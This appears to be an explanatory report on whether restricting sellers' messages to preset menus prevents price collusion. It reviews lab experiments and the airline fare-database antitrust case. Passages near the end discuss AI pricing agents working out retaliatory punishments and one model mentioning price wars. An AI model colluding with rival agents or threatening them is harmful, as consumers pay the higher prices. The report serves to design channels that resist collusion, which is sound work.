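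Shared habits sometimes made the task easier. When the whole alphabet was available, individual agents strongly preferred "A" before playing any rounds, and their groups always settled on it. Two sellers running the same model might likewise number prices the same way without learning to, for instance by both counting up from the lowest. But Ashery and colleagues also found group preferences that did not appear in individual agents' first choices, so testing a single agent may not reveal which convention a group will adopt.

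The agents had a much easier problem than A and B did. Their instructions were to maximise their points, they earned points only by matching, and they saw each round whether they had matched. The letters also didn't stand for anything, so the agents acquired a common habit but not a code in which different signals call for different actions. Experiments in which AI agents exchange only numbers come closer to testing whether they can develop such a code. Sellers trying to build a price code would have to learn it from their profits, which also rise and fall with demand, and each could gain by misleading the other.

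## Preset messages against free chat in a two-period pricing game

Sellers who understand all the preset messages on a menu may still not choose those that would help them collude. Cooper and Kühn tested this with 346 students at Case Western Reserve University, who played the two-period pricing game described earlier. Some could chat freely, while others had a menu that included the threat needed to make collusion stable. In the last round, 72 percent of the students who could chat before play chose the high price, compared with 12 percent of those with that menu.

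### The payoffs

The tables show how many points a seller earns in each period from its own price (rows), given the other seller's price (columns).

| First period | Other low | Other medium | Other high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 15 | 54 | 54 |
| **Medium** | −24 | 45 | 114 |
| **High** | −24 | −24 | 60 |

| Second period | Other low | Other medium | Other high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 30 | 56 | 56 |
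| **Medium** | 4 | 90 | 96 |
| **High** | 4 | 4 | 120 |

In the first period, the seller with the lower price serves the whole market, and sellers with equal prices split it. Each seller also pays a fixed cost of 24, so a seller whose rival undercuts it loses 24. If the game ended after this period, the only equilibrium would be for both to price low and earn 15.

The second table condenses an endless repetition of the first. With a discount factor of 2/3, all later periods together are worth twice one period's profit, so pricing high forever is worth 2 × 60 = 120, pricing medium forever 90, and pricing low forever 30. A low price in the second period therefore represents a permanent price war. The 96 in the medium row is what a seller gets by undercutting once more and then pricing low forever.

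Pricing high in both periods therefore earns a seller 180 points, while cheating earns 144 if both sellers then price low and 204 if both price medium. The milder punishment, a medium price, could still deter sellers from undercutting a medium price in the first period. Undercutting there gains only 9 points, and the cheater then loses 30 because both sellers price medium instead of high.

Cooper and Kühn made the medium price the cautious choice in the second period. A seller choosing between the medium and high prices should choose high only if it is at least 78 percent sure that the other seller will too. When both sellers choose the low price, they probably mean it as punishment.

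### Menus and chat

Everyone played the two-period game 20 times, with a randomly drawn partner each time. Nobody could send messages in the first ten rounds, and by the tenth, 86 percent of players chose the low price in the first period. From round 11, the rules differed between groups.

One group still had no messages. Another had a plain menu, on which each player suggested a first-period price for each seller or gave no response. A third had a contingent menu, on which players also suggested what the two should charge in the second period if they followed the first-period suggestion and if they didn't. Partners filled in their menus at the same time and saw each other's answers before setting prices.

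Players in the fourth group could chat before the first period until one of them chose a price. Those in the fifth could also chat after seeing the first-period prices, so a player facing punishment could try to argue against it. The instructions stressed that messages did not directly affect earnings, but did not advise players on what to say. They used letters in place of "low", "medium" and "high", and never mentioned prices.

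The contingent menu had three blanks, each with three possible prices, so a player who proposed the same price for both sellers could describe 27 plans. Only two of these make it more profitable to keep a high first-period price than to cheat, and both punish cheating with the low price. One rewards compliance with a high price in the second period (180 against 144 for cheating), and the other with a medium price (150 against 144).

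Cooper and Kühn, in *Online Appendix*, give the share of players who chose the high first-period price in every round. These are some of the figures:

| Messages allowed from round 11 | Players | Round 10 | Round 11 | Round 14 | Round 17 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 8% | 6% | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| Plain menu | 68 | 1% | 37% | 21% | 6% | 4% |
| Contingent menu | 74 | 3% | 49% | 24% | 15% | 12% |
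| Chat before play | 64 | 0% | 70% | 55% | 42% | 72% |
| Chat in both periods | 76 | 7% | 82% | 82% | 84% | 88% |

(Two of the three sessions with chat in both periods ran out of time, so the 88 percent comes from a single session.)

Every kind of message raised prices at first, but with the menus the effect wore off. Prices were still falling in both menu groups at the end, so a longer experiment might have shown a larger effect of the restriction. The contingent menu kept prices somewhat higher than the plain one throughout.

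In round 20, another 36 percent of players with the contingent menu chose the medium price, so nearly half were still pricing above the competitive level. Many of them were probably not colluding, because almost all the agreements in this group were for the high price, and a seller would choose the medium price to undercut it. This evidence suggests that the contingent menu greatly but gradually weakened collusion.

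Results for chat before play also depended on timing. The share choosing the high price fell until round 17 and then recovered, and both changes were statistically significant. If the trial had stopped at round 17, the gap would have been much smaller than it was three rounds later, with 42 percent choosing the high price with chat and 15 percent with the contingent menu.

### Punishment without an effective warning

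Pairs with the contingent menu agreed on first-period prices 55 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for pairs that could chat before play. This was partly because players with a menu could not revise their suggestions when they disagreed. But cheating was so common among those who did agree that, in Cooper and Kühn's view, collusion would probably have failed even if every pair had agreed.

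Each broken agreement also gave players a reason not to trust the next one. A seller who keeps the high price while its partner switches to medium loses 24, but could have earned 45 by switching too. In the first two rounds with the contingent menu, players who broke an agreement earned 26 more on average than players who kept it. By the last two rounds, the difference was 43.

Yet players in the menu group did punish cheating. When both players had kept an agreement, 99 percent of them chose the high price in the second period. When their partner had cheated, only 33 percent of honest players did. With chat before play, the share fell from 97 to 45 percent, so cheaters were more likely to face some punishment under the menu. The menu group lacked a warning severe enough to deter cheating.

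The menu allowed such a warning, and explicit threats appeared in 24 percent of pairs with the contingent menu, compared with 18 percent of pairs with chat before play. But 90 percent of the menu threats were to charge the medium price, while every explicit threat in the chat was to charge the low one. By that count, only about 2 percent of pairs with the menu saw a threat strong enough to deter cheating.

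The mild threats had no visible benefit. Of the players who had agreed on the high price and received a threat, 65 percent cheated, compared with 56 percent of those who received no threat. Threatened players had little reason not to cheat, because cheating after a menu threat lost them less than one point on average. Players gradually stopped making threats.

It isn't obvious why players chose the wrong punishment. Players using the menu were all asked what should happen after cheating, including those who had never thought about it. Before messages were available, medium was the most common second-period price, at 59 percent in round 10 for this group, so some players may have chosen the price they were used to. That could explain the number of mild threats but not the shortage of harsh ones, since anyone who would have thought of the low price in a chat could have selected it from the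 menu.

Cooper and Kühn's explanation is that open conversation leads people to think about the game in a more sophisticated way. If so, chat helped players work out which messages to send, in addition to carrying messages that a menu could have carried equally well.

### What threats and promises did in chat

To find out what made chat effective, Cooper and Kühn had two assistants who did not know the hypotheses classify the content of every conversation. They then estimated how each kind of message changed the probability that a player would cheat on an agreement, controlling for the other messages in the conversation and both players' behavior in the first ten rounds.

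| Message in the chat before play | Estimated change in cheating |
|---|---|
| Received an explicit threat | −26 percentage points |
| Sent an explicit threat | −40 percentage points |
| Sent a promise to be trustworthy | −19 percentage points |
| Received a promise to be trustworthy | No significant change |

The effect of receiving a threat is the most informative of these, because a player doesn't choose what a partner sends. It was still 22 to 29 points when Cooper and Kühn allowed for stable differences between individuals. A method meant to rule out any remaining link between the messages a player received and the player's own tendencies gave a less precise and implausibly large estimate of 60 points.

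The figures for sent messages are harder to interpret because a player who has already decided to cooperate may be more willing to threaten or promise. In that case, the message reflects the decision but doesn't cause it. Promises seem to have been fairly reliable signs of what the sender would do, but they didn't make the recipient any more cooperative.

These messages also changed the payoff from cheating. Players who had sent or received an explicit threat, or had sent a promise, earned about 28 points less on average if they cheated, and 14 percent did. The others earned about 24 points more if they cheated, and 36 percent did.

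Threats cannot explain all of the collusion with chat, though. In the first two rounds with chat, players received only four explicit threats, yet around 70 percent chose the high price. Over all ten rounds, players chose the high price about 60 percent of the time, while only 18 percent of pairs made a threat. The early collusion probably arose partly because players could easily reach agreements. Threats became more common later, and they better explain why collusion recovered with chat but never did with the menus.

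A designer who allowed free chat and filtered out threats might therefore still see a burst of high prices at the start.

### Reproach after cheating

After someone cheated in the first period, players who could chat again before the second behaved much as renegotiation theory predicts. In 89 percent of these conversations, at least one player suggested that both choose the high price, and when someone suggested this, 64 percent of pairs did it. The financial penalty for cheating was weaker than in any other group with messages. By rounds 15 and 16, cheating on an agreement earned players 35 points more than keeping it.

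But first-period collusion, which should have collapsed according to the theory, was higher and steadier than in any other group. Cooper and Kühn attribute this to victims' ability to rebuke cheaters, which the theory leaves out. Victims did so in 73 percent of cases, often with insults, and one wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas."

A cheated player loses no money by scolding the cheater, so a later agreement doesn't undo this punishment. Vague threats also reduced cheating in this group, by about 25 points among the players who received them, but had no significant effect when players could chat only before play. Cooper and Kühn suggest that players took the threats as warnings of verbal punishment.

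The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Of the 76 players, 56 were never scolded, and they cheated on only 2 percent of agreements. Cooper and Kühn infer that these players wanted to avoid being scolded. But victims scolded most cheaters, so the players who were never scolded were bound to include few cheaters. The other 20 players cheated on 49 percent of their agreements and kept cheating at about the same rate after being scolded.

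A menu version of the test fits the explanation better. Cooper and Kühn let players with the contingent menu send another preset message between the two periods, but only about their intended price. This did not change the level of collusion, which suggests that the chance to talk again was not enough and that players needed to be able to express anger. Cooper and Kühn doubt that the effect would be as strong among companies, where people may regard a broken agreement as part of business. An AI agent that cared only about profit would have no reason to mind insults, although one trained on human conversation might react to them anyway.

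### More turns to talk

Besides limiting vocabulary, the contingent menu had players send one message each, at the same time, so unlike players in chat, they couldn't answer a proposal or confirm that they had understood it. *Communication and Cooperation* (Cooper and Kühn, 2016), a follow-up in the *Southern Economic Journal*, examined whether these limits on exchange had caused the menu to fail.

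Cooper and Kühn first repeated the earlier experiment at Florida State University, leaving out the group that could chat in both periods. The new samples had 46 players with no messages, 48 with the plain menu, 94 with the contingent menu and 48 with chat. The groups ranked in the same order as before. Collusion was higher in Florida in every group that could communicate, and with chat nearly everyone chose the high price from the start, without the dip seen in the earlier experiment. Cooper and Kühn could not explain the difference between the two universities.

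They then let 71 players use the contingent menu in turn, so the second sender could see the first message and agree by copying it. Another 63 had two turns each, which allowed a counter-proposal. Both changes made agreements much more common, but neither had a significant effect on first-period prices. In all three groups, the high price became popular when messages started and then became less so.

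Players used the extra turns to agree on simpler plans rather than on a punishment. A contingent message named different second-period prices depending on what happened in the first period. The share of games with such a message fell from 33 percent with simultaneous messages to 28 percent with one turn each and 17 percent with two. When pairs agreed on a complete plan, 96 percent of the time they agreed to price high in the second period whatever happened in the first. They agreed on a contingent plan in only 17 of 1,140 games across the three groups.

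Pairs that used contingent messages were much more likely to keep their agreements. Among players who had agreed on the high price, 44 percent charged it when neither final message was contingent, 70 percent when one was, and 93 percent when both were.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, where menu threats seemed to have no effect. The threats may have differed in severity, since the Florida category covers both mild and harsh punishments. Or the players who thought to send contingent messages may have understood the game better and been more inclined to cooperate anyway. Cooper and Kühn didn't assign messages at random, so the rise from 44 to 93 percent doesn't show how much collusion would increase if more players sent contingent messages. There were also few contingent agreements, so the 93 percent probably comes from a small number of games.

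As in the first experiment, players punished cheating even when they hadn't threatened to. In pairs that had agreed to price high in both periods regardless of what happened in the first, 82 percent of players chose the high price in the second period if their partner had kept the agreement. Only 56 percent did so if the partner had priced medium, and 45 percent if the partner had priced low.

Players may also have made weak use of threats because the two periods looked too different for them to see the connection. To test this, Cooper and Kühn added a period so that the first two had the same payoff table apart from scale. Players then responded more strongly to their partners' actions, but they were no more likely to collude in the first period, and with the plain menu they colluded slightly less.

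Cooper and Kühn didn't try a contingent menu in the longer game because it would have needed too many options. Even a plan that depended only on whether the sellers had followed it in each earlier period would need seven prices: one for the first period, two for the second and four for the third. With three choices for each price, there would be 2,187 possible plans, up from 27 in the two-period game. In chat, a short sentence such as "if you ever undercut me, I'll price low from then on" covers a game of any length. But a designer could put that sentence on a menu as a single entry, so longer games don't necessarily make a small menu safe.

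The follow-up rules out the lack of back-and-forth as the main reason the menu failed, but it doesn't show that every menu would fail. Cooper and Kühn accept that a menu with enough additional messages might support as much collusion as chat.

### Would AI agents choose the harsher threat?

The contingent menu failed in these experiments because people rarely used the option that would have made it work. An AI agent might use it, since working out which threat deters cheating takes only a few additions, which a language model can do easily if it has the payoff tables. Agents able to compare the payoffs might name the low price as the punishment, and the contingent menu might then support about as much collusion as chat. Cooper and Kühn's experiments can't test this because all their players were people.

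Some evidence from language models conflicts with this. Tran and Yu let small models send one free-text message per period in a simulated trading market. The messages mostly proposed acting together. Although the agents could write anything, none of the messages contained a threat, and the agents didn't respond when another agent deviated.

Like the students with the menu, the small models that Tran and Yu trained to set prices seldom used an effective punishment available to them. Their rival was programmed to keep cheating unless a price war deterred it. A price war would have been profitable, but in each of nine training runs the model tried one only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 opportunities. When the researchers forced a price war in one out of ten responses to cheating, the models learned to start price wars on their own, though in most runs only in situations like those where the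 researchers had forced them.

A stronger model, GPT-5.2, by contrast, mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses when setting prices, and it matched a rival's price cuts in full. None of these agents played Cooper and Kühn's game or chose from a contingent menu, so the hypothesis remains open. It seems more plausible for models that reason about payoffs before acting than for the small ones, so a menu tested only with weak agents could look safer than it is.

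A direct test would give agents the two payoff tables and the contingent menu, then count how often they named the low price as the response to cheating. The experimenter could also remove that option from the menu. If collusion then collapsed, the agents had needed to state the threat. If it continued, they were probably working out the punishment themselves and expecting their partners to do the same.

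## Price announcements, bare promises and chat in other experiments

Cooper and Kühn's students were paired at random for each game, so no pair could develop a habit of pricing high together. Sellers in a real market usually face the same rivals repeatedly, and a very limited channel can then be enough for collusion. Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal (2016), in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, let sellers in fixed groups announce only a price before each round of trading. Some pairs still settled near the monopoly price and stayed there.

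### Announcements between two equal sellers

The sellers were students at Chapman University, in groups of two, three or four. They sold an identical product to simulated buyers, who bought 150 − P units at a price of P. In each period, a seller chose its price and the most units it was willing to sell. Each group could produce 24 units at a cost of 10 each, and any further units cost 54. If everyone charges the same price P, and P is at least 54, the group's joint profit is

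$$1056 + (P-54)(150-P).$$

At the competitive price of 54 or 55, sellers earn money almost entirely on the 24 cheap units. Joint profit is highest, at 3,360, when the price is 102.

Groups stayed together for at least 40 periods, after which each period had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another. Some groups had no messages. In others, each seller could announce one price for the coming period, at the same time as its rivals, and was then free to charge something else. The remaining groups could chat for a minute before each period. These are the average prices in periods 21 to 40, when sellers had had time to learn the game:

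| Sellers | No messages | Announcements | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, equal costs | 69.5 | 79.5 | 98.9 |
| Two, unequal costs | 63.0 | 70.6 | 99.5 |
| Three, equal costs | 56.3 | 57.7 | – |
| Four, equal costs | – | 59.2 | 93.4 |

(Harrington and colleagues did not run the two missing combinations.)

With 55 as the competitive price, two equal sellers had a price index of 0.31 without communication, 0.52 with announcements and 0.93 with chat. But hardly any of the 12 pairs with announcements had an index near 0.52. Five charged prices close to 102, and another five stayed near the competitive price apart from some failed attempts to raise prices.

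With so few pairs, the rise from 69.5 to 79.5 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). A regression on the prices in every period does find a significant effect of 10, but its 980 observations come from only 49 pairs. The profits of individual pairs are more persuasive, because four of the 12 pairs with announcements had higher and steadier profits than any of the 12 silent pairs. Those four pairs matter more than the average to a designer who wants to rule out collusion.

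Price announcements are also the best counterexample to the idea that menus cannot support collusion. An announced price is a message from a fixed vocabulary and cannot include a condition or a threat. Cooper and Kühn's plain menu allowed much the same kind of message, but by the last round only 4 percent of its users chose the high price.

The results probably differ because Harrington and colleagues kept pairs together. A seller that was undercut could cut its own price in the next period, so the pair mainly needed a target price, whereas Cooper and Kühn's players also had to settle on a harsh punishment. The experiments also differ in payoffs and game length, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

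### Unequal sellers need more than a price

In the unequal pairs, one seller had 18 of the cheap units and the other had 6. Announcements raised their average price from 63.0 to 70.6, and this time the increase was statistically significant (p = 0.017). But the sellers hardly coordinated any better, charging the same price above the competitive level in 2.9 of the 20 periods, compared with 1.8 without announcements. For equal sellers, that number rose from 3.5 to 9.0.

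No unequal pair with announcements reached high and stable profits. Harrington and colleagues suggest that the higher prices may come from failed attempts to collude, in which one seller raises its price and the other doesn't follow. Customers still pay more in that case, even though no one is enforcing an agreement.

Equal sellers can make an obvious deal to charge the same price and split the customers evenly. Unequal sellers may need to divide the customers some other way. Harrington and colleagues consider one possible punishment, in which a cheater sells nothing for a period. Collusion at a price of 102 is then stable only if the high-cost seller gets at least 50.4 percent of sales and the low-cost seller at least 40.3 percent. The sellers could arrange this if both charged 102 and the low-cost seller stopped at 19 of the 48 units. But they would have to agree on a quantity, and they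 could announce only prices.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Splitting the market evenly at a price of 102 would have earned the two sellers 1,944 and 1,416 per period, compared with 792 and 264 at a price of 54. The sellers could have proposed that split through announcements alone, but the pairs didn't manage it either. Harrington and colleagues also point out that announcements seem to have worked for airlines, which differ from one another much more than the sellers in the experiment did.

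Chat solved the problem for most of the unequal pairs. Seven of the 12 settled on identical prices near the monopoly level, and three found other arrangements. In one of these, the high-cost seller charged 82 and limited itself to 42 units, while the low-cost seller charged 90 and served the 18 remaining buyers. Each earned 1,440. The other two pairs took turns selling, one at 102 and the other at 145, where only five buyers were left. The pair at 145 had a price index of about 1.9, but its sellers together averaged 639 per period, less than the 1,056 they would have earned by competing.

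### More than two sellers

Among three or four sellers, announcements barely raised prices above the competitive level, even though collusion would still have been profitable. Even four sellers need a δ of only about 3/4 to sustain collusion, much as in the cartridge game, and the 80 percent chance of another period acts like a δ of 0.8. And when four sellers could chat, their median price was 102.

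Harrington and colleagues think the difficulty lies in what sellers believe about each other. With two sellers, A only has to convince B that A will price high. With three, B may believe A but doubt that C believes A, and one seller with a low price can take customers from both of the others. A minute of chat lets each seller hear the others agree.

Earlier experiments also found that price announcements had little lasting effect. In *The Effects of Non-binding Price Announcements on Posted-Offer Markets* (Holt and Davis, 1990), sellers could announce a price before committing to one. According to *Leniency Programs and the Design of Antitrust* (Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek, 2021), the announcements had a large effect on prices at first, but the effect soon disappeared. Harrington and colleagues list several later experiments with the same pattern.

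Their own results were more mixed. With four sellers, the average price fell from 63.2 in the first 20 periods to 59.2 in the next 20. With two equal sellers, it rose from 72.9 to 79.5, apparently because some pairs took time to coordinate. A short trial of a price menu could therefore overstate the risk of collusion in a larger group and understate it for a pair.

*Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) measured the effect of chat in groups of different sizes, with six groups of each size. Students at the University of Exeter played sellers with no production costs. Each of 300 simulated buyers would pay up to 100 for one unit, and the cheapest seller served them all. Each group played 29 periods without chat, then 24 periods with a minute of chat before each.

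| Sellers | Average price in silence | Average price with chat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Chat raised the price by about 43 with two sellers, 75 with four and 54 with eight. Two sellers had less to gain because they already charged about 50 without chat. Eight gained less than four because they found it harder to sustain an agreement. In theory, they should not have been able to sustain one at all once the random ending began, because each period then had a 5/6 chance of being followed by another and eight sellers need a chance of at least 7/8. The peak at four sellers is uncertain because the difference between the gains of two and four sellers is only borderline significant (p = 0.055).

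Fonseca and Normann's results suggest where a menu of fixed messages might be useful, although they did not test one. If two sellers can already keep prices well above cost without talking, restricting their messages would solve only part of the problem. Four sellers who price near cost in silence depend much more on talking to raise prices. In Harrington and colleagues' market, four sellers averaged 93.4 with chat and 59.2 with announcements, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). This is the strongest evidence in these experiments for a fixed vocabulary, though it comes from only six groups in each condition.

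### Agreements that outlast the conversation

Restricting messages may do less to prevent collusion if the sellers have already talked. Fonseca and Normann had six groups of four sellers chat in the first half of the experiment and play the second half in silence. Their average price was 89.0 with chat and 67.0 without it, although it declined over time. Groups of four that started in silence averaged 6.0, and those that never chatted averaged 5.7 in their second half, so practice alone does not explain the difference.

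In *Communication and Market Sharing*, Freitag, Roux and Thöni found that a single conversation could have a similar effect. Their main experiment had three firms and three markets. The price in each market was 74 minus the total quantity on sale, and each unit cost 2 to make. The competitive price was 20 and the most profitable joint price was 38. Each firm could sell only in its home market for the first five periods, then in all three markets for the remaining 15.

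Some groups had one three-minute chat, between periods 10 and 11. Separately, some groups saw a record after each period of how much each firm had sold in each market, while the others saw only their own sales and the total. These are the average prices in periods 11 to 20:

| | Totals only | Records for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| **No chat** | 21.8 | 23.7 |
| **One chat** | 33.8 | 34.1 |

Talking about the future therefore raised prices far more than information about the past. The difference between 21.8 and 23.7 was not statistically significant, though records alone raised prices significantly in a version with a fourth market. The result doesn't show that collusion can work without monitoring, because even firms without individual records could see that someone had entered their home market, though they couldn't see who. The records only improved monitoring that already worked fairly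 well, so they had less to add than the chat did.

Prices rose much more after the chat in groups that reached an agreement, which Freitag and colleagues counted only if all three firms had said they wanted the same plan. Across all their sessions with chat, 42 percent of groups agreed to keep to their home markets, and their prices rose by 36 percent. Another 26 percent agreed to limit output in other ways, and their prices rose by 32 percent. Prices in the remaining groups rose only slightly. Firms that were already inclined to cooperate may also have been more likely to agree, so the agreements may not explain the whole increase.

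These agreements were simple. In one conversation, a firm proposed that each of them sell 12 units in every market. Another suggested that each sell 36 at home instead, saying this was easier, and the other two accepted. They could have agreed on this plan using a menu with only two messages, "everyone stays at home" and "agreed". Yet firms without chat almost never divided the markets this way, even though they had all begun the experiment with a home market. Free-form chat may have helped the firms that had it to notice the plan and be sure that the others had noticed it too. Freitag and colleagues had no menu treatment, so they could not test whether seeing the plan on a list would have had the same effect.

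A simple plan also seems to have helped agreements last. Agreements made in the chat held for four periods on average in sessions with one market, where the firms could not divide territory, compared with seven in sessions with several markets. After their chat, the single-market groups started close to the collusive level but drifted back towards competition.

### Agreements about more than price

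Sellers may have to agree on matters that a list of prices doesn't cover. Many competition authorities run leniency programmes, which reduce the fine for a cartel member that reports the cartel. Members then have to trust each other not to undercut the agreed price or report the cartel. Dijkstra and colleagues tested whether free chat could build that much trust.

Their 140 participants, students at the University of Groningen, played in fixed pairs for at least 20 periods. Each seller chose a whole-number price from 1 to 10, and the seller with the lower price took the market. Before each period, the pair could chat if both wanted to. One version had no authority and no fine. In the others, chatting made sellers liable to a fine of 9, whatever they talked about. In one of these, an authority had a 15 percent chance per period of discovering a cartel. Two further versions kept that overall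 chance and let sellers report each other in return for a lower fine.

| | Authority, no reporting | Authority with leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Periods in which a pair could be fined for talking | 38.5% | 25.0% |
| Average period of a pair's first cartel | 4.4 | 8.7 |
| Average price, periods 1–5 | 7.80 | 5.66 |
| Average price, periods 16–20 | 8.32 | 8.21 |

Leniency delayed collusion but didn't prevent it. The difference in the first row is not statistically significant, and that row also understates how much the sellers cooperated. Once the authority had fined a pair, Dijkstra and colleagues no longer counted it as a cartel unless it talked again, but many pairs kept to the old price without talking. Under leniency, the average price outside a cartel was 3.40 for pairs that had never formed one and 9.02 for pairs that had.

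The conversations help to explain this. Over 90 percent of the pairs that chatted under leniency discussed whether to report, and 73 percent agreed not to, even if the authority opened an investigation. Some also agreed never to chat again, which kept them from becoming liable a second time. In its first conversation, one pair agreed to set a price of 10, not to report, not to talk again, and to punish cheating by reporting to the authority. Of all these terms, only the price could have gone into a price announcement.

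In the experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues, sellers who had agreed on a price under leniency broke the agreement only 8 percent of the time. Dijkstra and colleagues contrast this with an experiment that Hinloopen and Soetevent published in 2008, in which sellers could communicate only by indicating acceptable price ranges and broke agreements under leniency 97 percent of the time. Some of the difference may have nothing to do with vocabulary, because Dijkstra and colleagues did not test a restricted channel themselves and the earlier experiment used three sellers instead of two.

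Free chat also lets sellers repair an agreement after someone has broken it. In one Groningen pair, a seller who had charged 9 offered to charge 10 in the next period and let the other charge 9 to make up its loss. A pair in Fonseca and Normann's experiment worked out the same compensation after an apology. Across all their groups, 19 cases of cheating followed a period in which everyone had charged 100. In eight of them, the price was at least 99 in the period after the cheating.

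More talk didn't always help sellers keep prices high, especially in large groups. One group of eight sellers held the price at 100 for 12 periods before a seller undercut it. Another seller threatened a price war, the cheater apologised, and everyone agreed to carry on. In the next period, the same seller and one other cheated. More threats followed, but one member argued that they would all earn more by sticking to 100, and the group put off the punishment again. By the time someone priced at zero, the threats no longer deterred cheating, and the price averaged 38.4 for the rest of the experiment. This is close to what renegotiation theory predicts.

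### Naming the price and hinting at it

Sellers who can write anything may still avoid naming a price, for instance because someone might read their messages. *How Communication Makes the Difference between a Cartel and Tacit Collusion* (Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen, 2022) studied what happens when sellers avoid naming one. Groups of three sellers played at least 25 rounds and could chat before every round except the first. The competitive price was 3 and the most profitable joint price was 9. In 50 of the 73 groups, another participant played the competition authority, who could read the chats during an investigation and fine sellers for what they had written and done.

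Without an authority, the sellers discussed prices openly and kept almost perfectly to a price of 9. With an authority, fewer groups coordinated and more of them hinted, for example by discussing excuses for a price rise. Andres and colleagues used software to sort the messages by topic and found that the hints had no effect on prices or even lowered them. They estimate that about a fifth of the authority's effect on prices came from discouraging explicit price talk. The rest must have come from other effects of the sanctions, such as making collusion less profitable.

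Andres and Bruttel (2024), in *Communicating Cartel Intentions*, found a similar gap between explicit and indirect talk among pairs of sellers who could charge up to 10. After ten silent rounds, some pairs got a five-minute chat whether or not they had asked for one. Over the next ten rounds, the 25 pairs whose conversations the software classed as explicit charged about 8.2 on average. The 35 pairs with indirect conversations charged about 6.2, not much more than the 5.5 to 5.8 charged in other sessions by pairs whose chat stayed closed because at least one seller had declined it. The explicit conversations used many numbers and words such as "agreement" and "profit", while the indirect ones used less specific words such as "high".

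If this pattern carries over to menus, whether a menu contains figures matters a great deal. A and B's "raise" looks more like a hint than an explicit proposal, so it might have little effect unless they develop a code for prices. But a seller who hints in free chat could have named a price, and choosing not to may make the other seller doubt its commitment. A menu without figures removes that choice, so B has no reason to take A's vagueness as reluctance. Sellers in free chat also chose how explicit to be, and those who named a price may have been readier to collude in the first place.

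### Promises and willingness to talk

A menu could also include a promise. *Bare Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2010) tested one in a game where one player decides whether to trust another, who could gain by letting them down. The second player could send either a ready-made promise to cooperate or a blank message. The ready-made promise increased cooperation much less than free-form messages had in the same researchers' earlier experiment, where players often wrote promises in their own words. Neither experiment involved prices, but the result suggests that a promise works partly because the sender wrote it.

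A simple preset signal can still have a large effect in the right place. Before the chat, Andres and Bruttel asked each seller whether it wanted to talk about prices, and in some sessions they showed both sellers the answers. Among pairs who got a chat regardless of their answers, the average prices afterwards were:

| | Answers shown | Answers hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers said yes | 8.84 | 7.47 |
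| At least one said no | 5.24 | 7.28 |

The increase in the first row is weak evidence because it comes from only 17 pairs (p = 0.09). The drop in the second row is clearer (p = 0.01). When sellers knew that one of them had not wanted to talk, prices after chatting were no higher than without chat. Five of those pairs discussed prices explicitly, but their prices averaged only 4.97.

So one yes-or-no answer could decide whether sellers acted on what they said afterwards. A "yes" may have been believable because it carried some risk, since sellers didn't yet know whether agreeing to chat would itself expose them to a fine. Choosing "yes" from an ordinary menu would carry no such risk.

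## Real markets that restricted what firms could signal

The US government alleged that eight airlines fixed fares between 1988 and 1990 through a shared database that had no field for messages. The Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which the airlines jointly owned, collected fares from nearly every domestic carrier at least once each workday and sent them to the other carriers and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) presents the settlement that ended the case and explains how, in the government's view, the airlines used ordinary data fields to send each other messages.

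### How airlines bargained in a fare database

| Field | Ordinary purpose | Alleged use between airlines |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket date | When a fare goes on sale | Proposing an increase |
| Last ticket date | When a fare stops being sold | Offering to end a discount |
| Footnote label, such as "A" or "32" | Identifies a footnote | Marking fares in different cities as parts of one deal |
| Fare code | Class and conditions of the ticket | Showing which rival a fare was aimed at |

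An airline could file a higher fare with a first ticket date two weeks away, then postpone the date or withdraw the fare. Nobody could buy a ticket at the higher fare in the meantime, so the airline lost no customers by proposing the increase. Economists call such filings "cheap talk."

An airline that liked the proposal filed the same fares for the same cities with the same date, while one that wanted something else filed a counter-proposal. The airlines kept postponing the date, often for several weeks, until they all agreed, and then their fares rose on the same day. A Continental employee wrote that the new fare levels could be "delayed again and again until we have the full cooperation" of the other carriers.

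The government's most detailed example dates from April 1989. American had discounted a few of its flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta responded by discounting all of its flights on the route. American matched Delta but added a last ticket date only a few days away, which suggested it did not want the wider discount to continue. It also filed the same fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same footnote label and last ticket date. A Delta employee called this an "obvious retaliation". Delta cut its discount back to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. Some travellers then paid up to $138 more for a round trip between Dallas and Chicago.

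American had in effect told Delta, "We will stop discounting your route if you stop discounting ours." The database had no entry for "if", but using the same label on both routes conveyed the condition. A designer who leaves conditional messages off a menu should also check whether agents can mark two entries as linked.

According to the Department of Justice, the labels also made punishment work better. Fares were public, so airlines could easily see a rival's price cut, but with thousands of routes and constant changes they could not easily tell the reason for it. Without a label, other airlines might have mistaken a punishment for cheating and cut their own fares, so labelling the cut made a wider price war less likely.

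The government identified more than 50 agreements. Its economic expert looked at 29 of the 400 markets affected by one of them and estimated that customers there had overpaid by at least $11 million. No court tested these claims because the airlines settled before trial. They admitted no wrongdoing, and American continued to deny that its pricing had been illegal.

### What the airline settlement left in place

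The settlement banned first ticket dates and allowed last ticket dates mainly for publicly advertised sales or for matching another airline's sale. Airlines could no longer show one another private labels, use two labels for identical footnotes, or attach a label to an empty footnote. Fare codes could describe only the ticket. The company running the database could not show airlines fare changes before sending those changes to the reservation systems.

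The government also tried to anticipate other ways airlines might signal to each other. An airline might, for instance, file a higher fare alongside an otherwise identical cheaper one. No sensible customer would buy the higher fare, but rivals would see the proposed price. The settlement therefore banned fares intended solely to communicate future prices.

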